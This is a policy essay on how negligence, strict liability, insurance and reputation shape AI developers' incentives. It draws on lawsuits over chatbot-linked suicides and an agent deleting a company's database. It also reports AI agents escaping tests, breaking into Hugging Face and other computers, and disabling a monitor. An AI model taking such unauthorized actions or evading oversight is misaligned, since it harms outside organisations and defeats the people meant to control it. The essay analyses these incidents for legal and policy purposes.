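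Suppose a developer could make its coding agent ask for permission before deleting a database. The change would cost $1 million a year, mostly in users' time, and would prevent 50 deletions costing $100,000 each. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that refused to make it would be negligent under Hand's test. The answer would be the same if the change instead removed a one in 1,000 chance of a single $5 billion loss.

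The formula therefore has no severity threshold, and it comes close to graded responsibility based on expected harm. It would also apply to a chatbot that encouraged ten people a year to kill themselves. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a precaution that saved all ten would be worth up to $130 million a year. The burden of a precaution can include lost benefits as well as money, so a developer could argue that a stricter chatbot would refuse too many harmless requests.

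Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Juries usually ask what a reasonable company would have done, and a victim must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. But the basic idea contradicts the claim that a company owes no special care below some number of deaths.

### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability is a legal duty to pay for harm you cause, even if you took care to avoid it. American courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether reasonable care could remove the danger. Severity can therefore help determine whether strict liability applies, but courts don't require a set number of deaths.

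Strict liability also affects how much of an activity a company does. Under negligence, a developer that runs its hacking tests with reasonable care pays nothing if an agent escapes anyway. Under strict liability it would pay for the escape, so it would have a reason to run fewer tests or to run them on weaker models.

Companies also face strict liability for defective products, but a bad design is harder to identify than a broken part. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave injured people two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test resembles Hand's formula, but it puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows far more about the product. A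 maker can also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger.

A bereaved family could argue that a chatbot should have ended a conversation about suicide methods and that a safer design was available. The developer would reply that ending such conversations abandons people who need help. A court would consider the chatbot's design even though only one person died.

### Harms too small or scattered to sue over

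In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that the threat of a lawsuit is a weak incentive when companies may escape suit or be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. They may escape suit if their victims are widely dispersed, or if the harm takes years to appear or is hard to trace. His theory favours liability where companies understand their risks better than regulators do, as AI developers often do. But many less severe AI failures cause the kinds of harm that he thought might not lead to a lawsuit.

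Suppose a chatbot's false advice costs someone $2,000, and proving the case would cost $30,000. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, so suing would lose money even if the person were certain to win. A cheaper court can make small claims worth bringing. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. However, he brought his claim against the airline, and the chatbot's developer had no part in the case.

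Contracts limit claims further. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. They have also sent most American disputes to individual arbitration, which stops users from combining small claims in a class action. Courts may refuse to apply such a cap to claims for death or injury, but they are more likely to enforce it when a user has lost work or a subscription fee.

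American tort law, which covers most claims for harm outside a contract, also tends to leave purely financial losses to contract law. PocketOS lost data and a lot of time when the agent deleted its database, but nobody was injured. PocketOS had used the model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic to sue under.

A court may award no damages even for a serious falsehood. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised the claim was untrue and didn't publish it. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had suffered no loss. That seems fair between Walters and OpenAI, but it gave OpenAI no financial reason to make ChatGPT more accurate.

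Much larger claims can fail because the claimant cannot prove causation. Suppose 20 people in a group of vulnerable users would have killed themselves in a given year anyway, and a chatbot's bad responses raise the number to 30. The chatbot has caused ten deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 30 is only a third. Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the families had only these statistics as evidence, all 30 would lose and the developer would pay nothing.

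Families suing over a death linked to a chatbot often have better evidence than people exposed to an invisible chemical, because a chatbot leaves a record of what it told the user. If the record shows the chatbot helping someone plan his death over several weeks, a jury may find causation much more easily. A record of months of bad advice does little to prove that the advice ended someone's marriage, since it was one influence among many.

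### Harms too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Shavell found in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company tends to take too little care.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $5 million, or $50 billion divided by 10,000. If a $20 million precaution would remove the risk, it would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but a developer that considers only its legal costs would not buy it.

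Negligence can give a developer slightly more incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a developer's expected liability payments are $5 million, and a $4 million precaution would halve the risk of disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce expected payments by $2.5 million, so buying it would lose money. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway, so the precaution would save the full $5 million, as long as courts accepted that it was enough.

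The argument applies less strongly to the leading developers, which are worth far more than $50 billion. A developer worth $500 billion would face $50 million of expected liability and would buy the $20 million precaution. It would still refuse a $60 million precaution, even though the benefit to society would exceed the cost. An AI company's value rests largely on hopes of future profit, and a catastrophe would probably destroy that value before victims could collect. But the owners would bear that loss, so they have a reason to avoid a catastrophe even if the victims would get little.

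Liability works best between these extremes. The 2010 explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. It cost BP roughly $65 billion, and the company survived. The table shows the same reasoning applied to a $50 billion AI developer.

| Harm | Would victims sue? | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| An afternoon wasted on a false answer | Almost never | Easily |
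| A small firm's deleted database | Sometimes, but contracts may limit the claim | Easily |
| One suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Often, if the family finds the conversations | Easily |
| 60 deaths at a chemical plant | Almost certainly | Yes |
| A $1 trillion attack on infrastructure | Yes, if the courts still function | About 5% |

This partly supports OpenAI's high threshold. Even a very valuable developer would become unable to pay for harm at roughly "hundreds of billions of dollars", so it makes sense to demand stronger precautions in advance against harm on that scale. Lawsuits already give a developer a strong incentive to prevent an industrial accident that kills dozens of people, but hardly any to prevent the smallest and most scattered failures, which voluntary policies also treat most loosely.

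### Punitive damages for smaller cases

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using small cases to make up for the weakness of liability in large ones. He argues that courts should award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a developer's model causes modest harm in a way that suggests a risk of catastrophe. The award would be larger if precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A break-in by an escaped agent might therefore lead to large punitive damages, but a chatbot's rude remark would not lead to any.

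The developer in the last example leaves $95 million of expected harm unpaid each year. Suppose its agents also cause 20 smaller incidents of the same kind each year, each costing $1 million. If courts added $4.75 million to each award, the developer would bear the full $100 million and would have good reason to buy the $20 million precaution. Courts could collect the money before a catastrophe, while the developer was still solvent.

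American law makes Weil's proposal difficult to adopt. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either, which he recognises as a significant change. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards will seldom be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. An award of $4.75 million on top of $1 million in compensation is below that ratio. But if the developer had only two incidents a year, each would need an extra $47.5 million, which is well above it.

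In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court added that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's proposal arguably goes further, because it would charge the company for harm that nobody has yet suffered. Legislators could change the rules on recklessness but could not override the constitutional limits.

Courts sometimes allow a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages when the loss is small and the misconduct is easy to get away with. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), two guests sued a motel that had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs. A federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each guest on top of $5,000 in compensation. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a company that escapes punishment half the time should pay twice as much when caught. The same reasoning would support higher punitive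 damages for lesser AI failures that few victims sue over.

A practical objection is that juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100, and awards would vary as much. Weil could rightly reply that an award of zero is also an estimate, and almost certainly too low, but that doesn't help a jury choose a figure. The smaller incidents would also have to be similar enough to the feared catastrophe to justify extra damages, and the evidence that small failures share a cause with large ones is stronger for cheating agents than for flattering chatbots. If a catastrophe came without any smaller incidents first, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the extra damages.

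Punitive damages might also discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by reviewing its own test records. A company that expected to pay millions for each such discovery would have reason to keep fewer records or review them less carefully. Courts could reduce this problem by lowering the award for companies that report promptly and raising it for those that hide incidents.

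### Chatbot deaths and the free-speech defence

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words and its users' right to receive them.

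This defence has some support in older cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. If a chatbot's answers count as ideas in the same way, a family can't recover damages merely by showing that the answers were dangerous.

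In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product for claims about design defects, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This distinction is useful but hard to apply to a language model, because the model's design determines its output. For example, training a model to flatter its users is a design choice, but its effect appears entirely in the model's words.

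In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Other families suing the company and Google, another defendant, had also agreed to settle. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the harm the companies paid for. The settlement spared Garcia a trial, but no appeals court has ruled on Judge Conway's decision in the case, and other courts need not follow it.

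Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in August 2025. Their claims include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had not caused the 16-year-old's death, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. OpenAI was in effect arguing that he had misused ChatGPT, which is a weak argument if its safeguards were easy to bypass.

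Later plaintiffs have made similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds "negligent undertaking", taking on a task that protects others and then doing it badly. This could make a developer liable for voluntary safety work done badly. A company that offers to detect users in crisis, for example, might owe them reasonable care in doing so. A cautious company might then promise less, much as California's fines give it a reason to keep promises out of its formal framework.

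Some victims never used the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman, suing as Doe, who says ChatGPT worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. She had sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and she alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Prosecutors later charged the user with communicating bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon. A company that has received a specific warning can't easily call the danger unforeseeable.

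Claimants have also filed more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in February 2026 at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The province has sued too, accusing OpenAI of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, as tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports. These cases are closer to misuse, because the attacker chose to kill. But a company can owe a duty to act on a danger it knows about even if it didn't create it. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

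The cases partly confirm that the law deals with lesser failures. Families sue over single deaths, which are far below any developer's severity threshold. But the suits concentrate on deaths, violence and severe mental illness. They provide little evidence about the much larger number of users whose chatbots misled them in ways too minor for a lawyer to take the case.

### States as plaintiffs

A state can sue on behalf of many people at once, which helps when no individual claim is worth bringing. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including the death in the Raine case and those of a Connecticut man and his mother, whom he killed before killing himself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told The San Francisco Standard that OpenAI could decide how to make ChatGPT safer, because his office was interested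 in the outcome (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). Leaving that decision to the company is an advantage of liability over detailed regulation, since the company knows more about its model than the state does.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of the complaint's ten counts concern unfair or deceptive business conduct. Negligence and product liability account for two each, and the last two allege public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General says he may bring such claims in the public interest, so he doesn't need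 to find a user whose own losses would justify the cost of a lawsuit.

Naming Altman personally could also ease the judgment-proof problem. His fortune could not pay for a catastrophe, but an executive who could lose his own money may be more careful than one who risks only shareholders' money. Florida would have to prove that he was personally responsible, which is harder than showing that the company's product was defective.

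Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Their suits could succeed where private ones fail, because a court can penalise a deceptive claim about safety without calculating each user's loss. But states have too few lawyers to pursue every possible failure, and they tend to choose cases that already have public attention.

### California's suit over escaped agents

On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue over OpenAI's agents attacking other organisations' computers, according to Reuters. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths, so the case tests whether the law can respond to a near miss.

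California's unfair competition claim covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure testing, failed to follow its own internal policies and removed safeguards while experimenting with its models. A free-speech defence would be weak against this claim because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. It would be even weaker against a claim about agents that broke into computers.

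The other claim is public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK reports that the state argues the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely. Such an order avoids the judgment-proof problem because it could prevent a catastrophe that OpenAI could never pay for.

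American courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. California won a long case against paint companies over lead in old houses, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the doctrine did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI could cite the Oklahoma decision, but California is suing over what happened during OpenAI's tests, which looks more like industrial pollution than the sale of a product.

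The penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But the state also alleges misleading statements, and courts can count those separately. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. In a case about surgical mesh, California courts counted enough misleading communications to make Johnson & Johnson pay about $302 million.

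Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily break the law, so the state needs to know what happened in each incident. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office and will continue to.

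OpenAI told CBS News that every major AI laboratory has the same problem. That may be relevant to whether California has treated the company fairly, but it is a poor defence of the company's level of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. Johnson reports that METR, which investigated the July attack, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If better methods are affordable, competitors' failure to use them is no excuse.

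At the top of its complaint, California cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. It could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Even so, the choice suggests that older laws with no death-toll threshold suit these events better than the law California wrote for frontier AI. Under the older laws, a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unfair, deceptive or a danger to the public, but would not need to find that it nearly killed 50 people.

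Four days earlier, advocacy groups including Public Citizen had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same unfair competition law. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Many of the incidents they cite did little measurable damage. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

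Unlike the state, private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a practice, so the groups may have standing. But a judge who agreed that agents had misbehaved could still think that halting five companies' work was out of proportion to these incidents.

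### Laws that change liability with severity

Most liability law does not change its rules when deaths pass a certain number. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would introduce such a threshold. Wired reported in April 2026 that the bill would protect a developer from liability when its frontier model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The developer would lose this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published the required safety reports. Wired also reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

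A leading developer could pay for 100 deaths, which would cost $1.3 billion at $13 million each. That threshold is therefore far too low for the argument that such a shield makes sense because companies can't pay for the worst catastrophes, so lawmakers should get safety commitments from them in advance. The shield would remove liability where it works best. A company that was careless, but not reckless, could also owe less for 100 deaths than for 99.

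American nuclear law limits what reactor operators owe after an accident, but makes them share the cost of compensating victims. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large power reactor's operator must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any loss beyond that. Because the operators pool their money, victims can receive more than one bankrupt company could provide. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, since each would pay for the others' accidents. It could also make them less careful about their own safety, unless riskier developers paid more into the fund.

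California has taken a different approach with AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to harms of every size. When a victim sues, the developer can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. Without this law, developers could try to avoid liability for their most autonomous systems, which are the most likely to surprise them.

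The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes two limits on liability that were based on the severity of harm. Under the 1985 rules it replaces, people bore the first €500 of any property damage, and countries could cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

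It also makes complicated cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows this was likely. A company remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates, which matters for chatbots because an update can suddenly change their personality.

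But the directive still excludes many lesser failures. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Someone could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but PocketOS could not. Someone with a diagnosed psychosis might have a claim, but someone who made a foolish investment because a chatbot flattered them would not. The families in the example of the 30 suicides would still struggle, because a one in three chance does not count as likely. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people sue over other kinds of harm from AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

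Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for new kinds of misbehaviour, but a developer whose own testers had noticed the fault before release would find it hard to use.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can extend liability beyond what a company could pay alone. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices and refuse cover until the developer fixes a fault. Shavell considered compulsory insurance as an answer to the judgment-proof problem, but noted that it can weaken a company's incentive to take care if the insurer can't see what the company does.

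Some insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

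An insurance broker at Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but feared a fault in a widely used model that caused thousands of losses at once. Ordinary insurance depends on accidents happening independently. If 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. If all 10,000 use the same agent, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update deletes every firm's data, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer would owe $1 billion in the year that happened.

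A database deletion can be a serious matter for the developer. PocketOS's loss was modest, but the same fault in every customer's agent could bankrupt an insurer. If insurers exclude such losses, customers bear them unless they can recover them from the developer, which their contracts may prevent.

A law could require developers to carry insurance up to a fixed amount and contribute to a shared fund for losses above it, as nuclear operators do. Insurers would need to know how often agents escape, ignore instructions or delete files, even when nobody loses money. Developers have this information, and the dispute over California's subpoenas suggests they will not always volunteer it.

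## What reputation punishes

A customer can leave a chatbot for a rival without a lawyer or proof of what caused the harm. Reputation might therefore punish failures too small or scattered for the courts. If it does, developers have a better excuse for leaving those failures out of their strictest policies.

### How a bad name costs money

A failure damages a firm's reputation when customers, employees or investors learn of it and expect it to affect them. Customers then buy less, employees leave or ask for more pay, and investors want a higher return. Suppose a developer earns $600 a year in profit from each business that uses its coding agent, and a business usually stays for five years. If the agent deletes some customers' files and 10,000 businesses leave, the developer loses $30 million, so it has good reason to spend $20 million to prevent the fault. If the agent damaged strangers'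 files instead, most customers might stay, and the same precaution would save the developer very little.

Economists usually estimate this cost from share prices. They take the fall in a firm's market value when the news comes out, allow for movements in the whole market, and subtract fines, damages and repair costs. The remainder is the reputational penalty, or what investors expect the firm to lose because people trust it less.

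For pollution, the reputational penalty, meaning the market value a company loses beyond its legal penalties, is close to zero. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost a significant amount of market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had figures for the fines in 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work with newer data and found that share prices fell by less than in the earlier study and that the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant.

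Fraud is very different. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 firms that American regulators had pursued for misleading investors about their finances. The reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied firms that British financial regulators had punished. The firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times their fines on average, but only misconduct that hurt customers or investors damaged their reputations.

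The likely explanation is self-interest. A steelmaker's customers get the same steel even if it poisons a river, but investors who have read one set of false accounts have reason to doubt the next. If AI developers' customers behave the same way, the pressure on developers should depend on who suffers and whether customers find out. The table applies this to failures of the kinds already described, and its last column is a prediction.

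| Failure | Who is harmed | Would customers find out? | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's database | The customer | At once | Strong |
| A chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision | The customer | Often not | Weak |
| An image tool undresses a stranger | An outsider | If the press reports it | Moderate at most |
| An agent escapes from a test and touches nothing | Nobody yet | Only if the developer tells them | Very weak |
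| An agent has a small chance of attacking a power grid | Mostly outsiders | Perhaps not until it happens | Weak |

Employees are a partial exception, because some of them care about harm to strangers. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. But employees can only object to what they know about, and a company can dismiss them.

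### Share prices after AI failures

There is much less research on AI failures. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Failures of accuracy reduced it most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits the prediction, since an inaccurate product fails its paying customers, while an unfair one often harms other people. Small firms lost more than large ones, which suggests that the biggest developers face the least pressure. The results don't apply to failures that stayed hidden, because investors can only react to news.

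*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that AI incidents cost financial firms an average of 21% of their market value in the short term, but its sample was only five firms. If one firm had lost 80% for some other reason and the other four had lost about 6% each, the average would still be about 21%.

The size of a fall in a company's share price can also have little to do with the harm its model caused. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard showed it making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value in a day. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors seem to have taken it as a sign that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

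Company filings give a broader view of which failures worry investors. Publicly traded American companies must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems, and checked whether each company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

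The gap also appears when the researchers sort incidents by victim. Companies never mentioned the type of risk for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society. The difference between system failures and social harms also held within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned investors in advance about the type of risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms.

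Before 2024, companies left out the type of risk in 85% of incidents that demeaned a social group, a lesser kind of failure that includes discriminatory or toxic output. Since then they have left it out in only 3%. The change followed the launch of ChatGPT and coincided with new European rules, and the researchers can't separate their effects. Still, the change shows that harm to outsiders can become a business risk, perhaps because regulators and victims find ways to make companies pay for it.

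These figures measure what companies tell investors, which may differ from what failures cost them. A company might omit a real cost, or report a trivial one on its lawyers' advice. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### xAI after the Grok images

xAI is a good test because most of the people in Grok's sexualised images were not its customers. On 6 January 2026, while the scandal was in the news, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, more than the $15 billion it had sought. Apptopia, a firm that estimates app use, put Grok's share of the American chatbot market at about 18% that month, up from about 14% in December. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, so the quickest penalties came from governments.

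This is what the pollution studies would predict, but it doesn't prove that the scandal didn't hurt xAI. The investors had probably agreed terms before most of the images appeared. Grok is also built into X, where it reaches people who weren't looking for a chatbot, and some new users may have come because of the publicity. Without the scandal, xAI might have grown even faster. The evidence does rule out a loss of customers large enough to threaten the company.

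### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's earlier failures had little visible effect on its growth. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, shortly before the sycophantic update, and about 800 million that October, after the Raine family sued. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion. New features and general enthusiasm for AI could easily have hidden the loss of a few million users.

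The attack on Hugging Face is harder to assess. OpenAI has no public share price, so nobody can compare its market value the day before the announcement with its value the day after. Revenue isn't a reliable measure either. If sales grew by 60% but would have grown by 80% without the attack, the attack was expensive even though revenue rose. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which would tend to reduce its sales whatever customers thought of the attack.

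A failure that hurts an outsider can damage a firm's reputation if customers learn something from it about their own risk. In theory, the attack should therefore worry customers more than Grok's images did. Hugging Face was an outsider, but a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its payroll may reasonably wonder what the agents would do to get past an obstacle there.

Customers may also blame AI in general instead of one developer. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of worries about privacy and security. If people who distrust one chatbot use all of them less, the rivals of the developer at fault bear part of the loss. Each developer then has too little reason to prevent such failures, although it gains a reason to press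 its rivals to behave better.

### Which harms move the public

People who keep using a product can still demand laws against it. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest and social movements, ran a randomised trial to test which AI harms make people willing to act. The 3,467 participants, all British adults, read about different harms. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harms came first with 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction came last with 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

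Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a separate test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to pressure politicians, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that work.

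Both results partly support reserving a developer's strictest policies for catastrophe. If the public is slow to act over extinction, somebody else has to take responsibility for preventing it. A suicide already attracts attention without a safety framework. But public concern covers lesser failures very unevenly. The top harm in the British trial, environmental damage, isn't model misbehaviour. The harm closest to what a flattering chatbot might cause, damage to relationships, scored only 38. A wrongly deleted database or an agent that quietly disables a monitor would probably concern even fewer people.

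People who are willing to sign a petition may also not be willing to cancel a subscription. Public anger often reaches a company through politicians, prosecutors and regulators, and the harm to the company then comes from fines and court orders. The results for pollution were similar, with legal penalties accounting for most of the loss. A developer that cites public opinion as a reason not to have binding rules is therefore relying on pressure that works largely by producing such rules.

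### When customers prefer the fault

Customers can't punish a failure they enjoy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

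A developer that reduces flattery may therefore lose business to one that doesn't. OpenAI faced a similar risk in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some protesters had other reasons, such as preferring GPT-4o's creative writing, but the protest still put commercial pressure on OpenAI to keep a model whose agreeableness had already caused the company trouble.

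The harm from flattery often falls on people other than the user, such as a partner the user is quarrelling with, who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Even a user who suffers may blame himself or his partner. Customer choice gives the developer an incentive to flatter, so the argument that the market already deals with lesser harms is weakest for this kind of failure.

### Reasons to keep quiet

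A developer's reputation depends on what the public knows, and the developer often controls that information. Suppose that admitting a failure would cost a company $20 million in lost business, while a leak would cost it $50 million because the company would also look dishonest. If the chance of a leak is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $5 million, which is $15 million less than admitting the failure. Disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of a leak is above 40%. That threshold rises if the public treats companies that confess more harshly.

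The filings are consistent with this reasoning. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents to investors. Even when a company had already warned about the type of risk, it usually left the warning unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already come true. Many incidents were too small relative to the company's size to report, so the low rate doesn't by itself show concealment.

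A vague warning can even protect a company's share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. That gives companies a reason to publish long lists of things that might go wrong, but no similar reason to report which of them did. Compulsory and specific disclosure seems to work better. After American mining companies had to include their safety records in financial reports, injuries at their mines fell.

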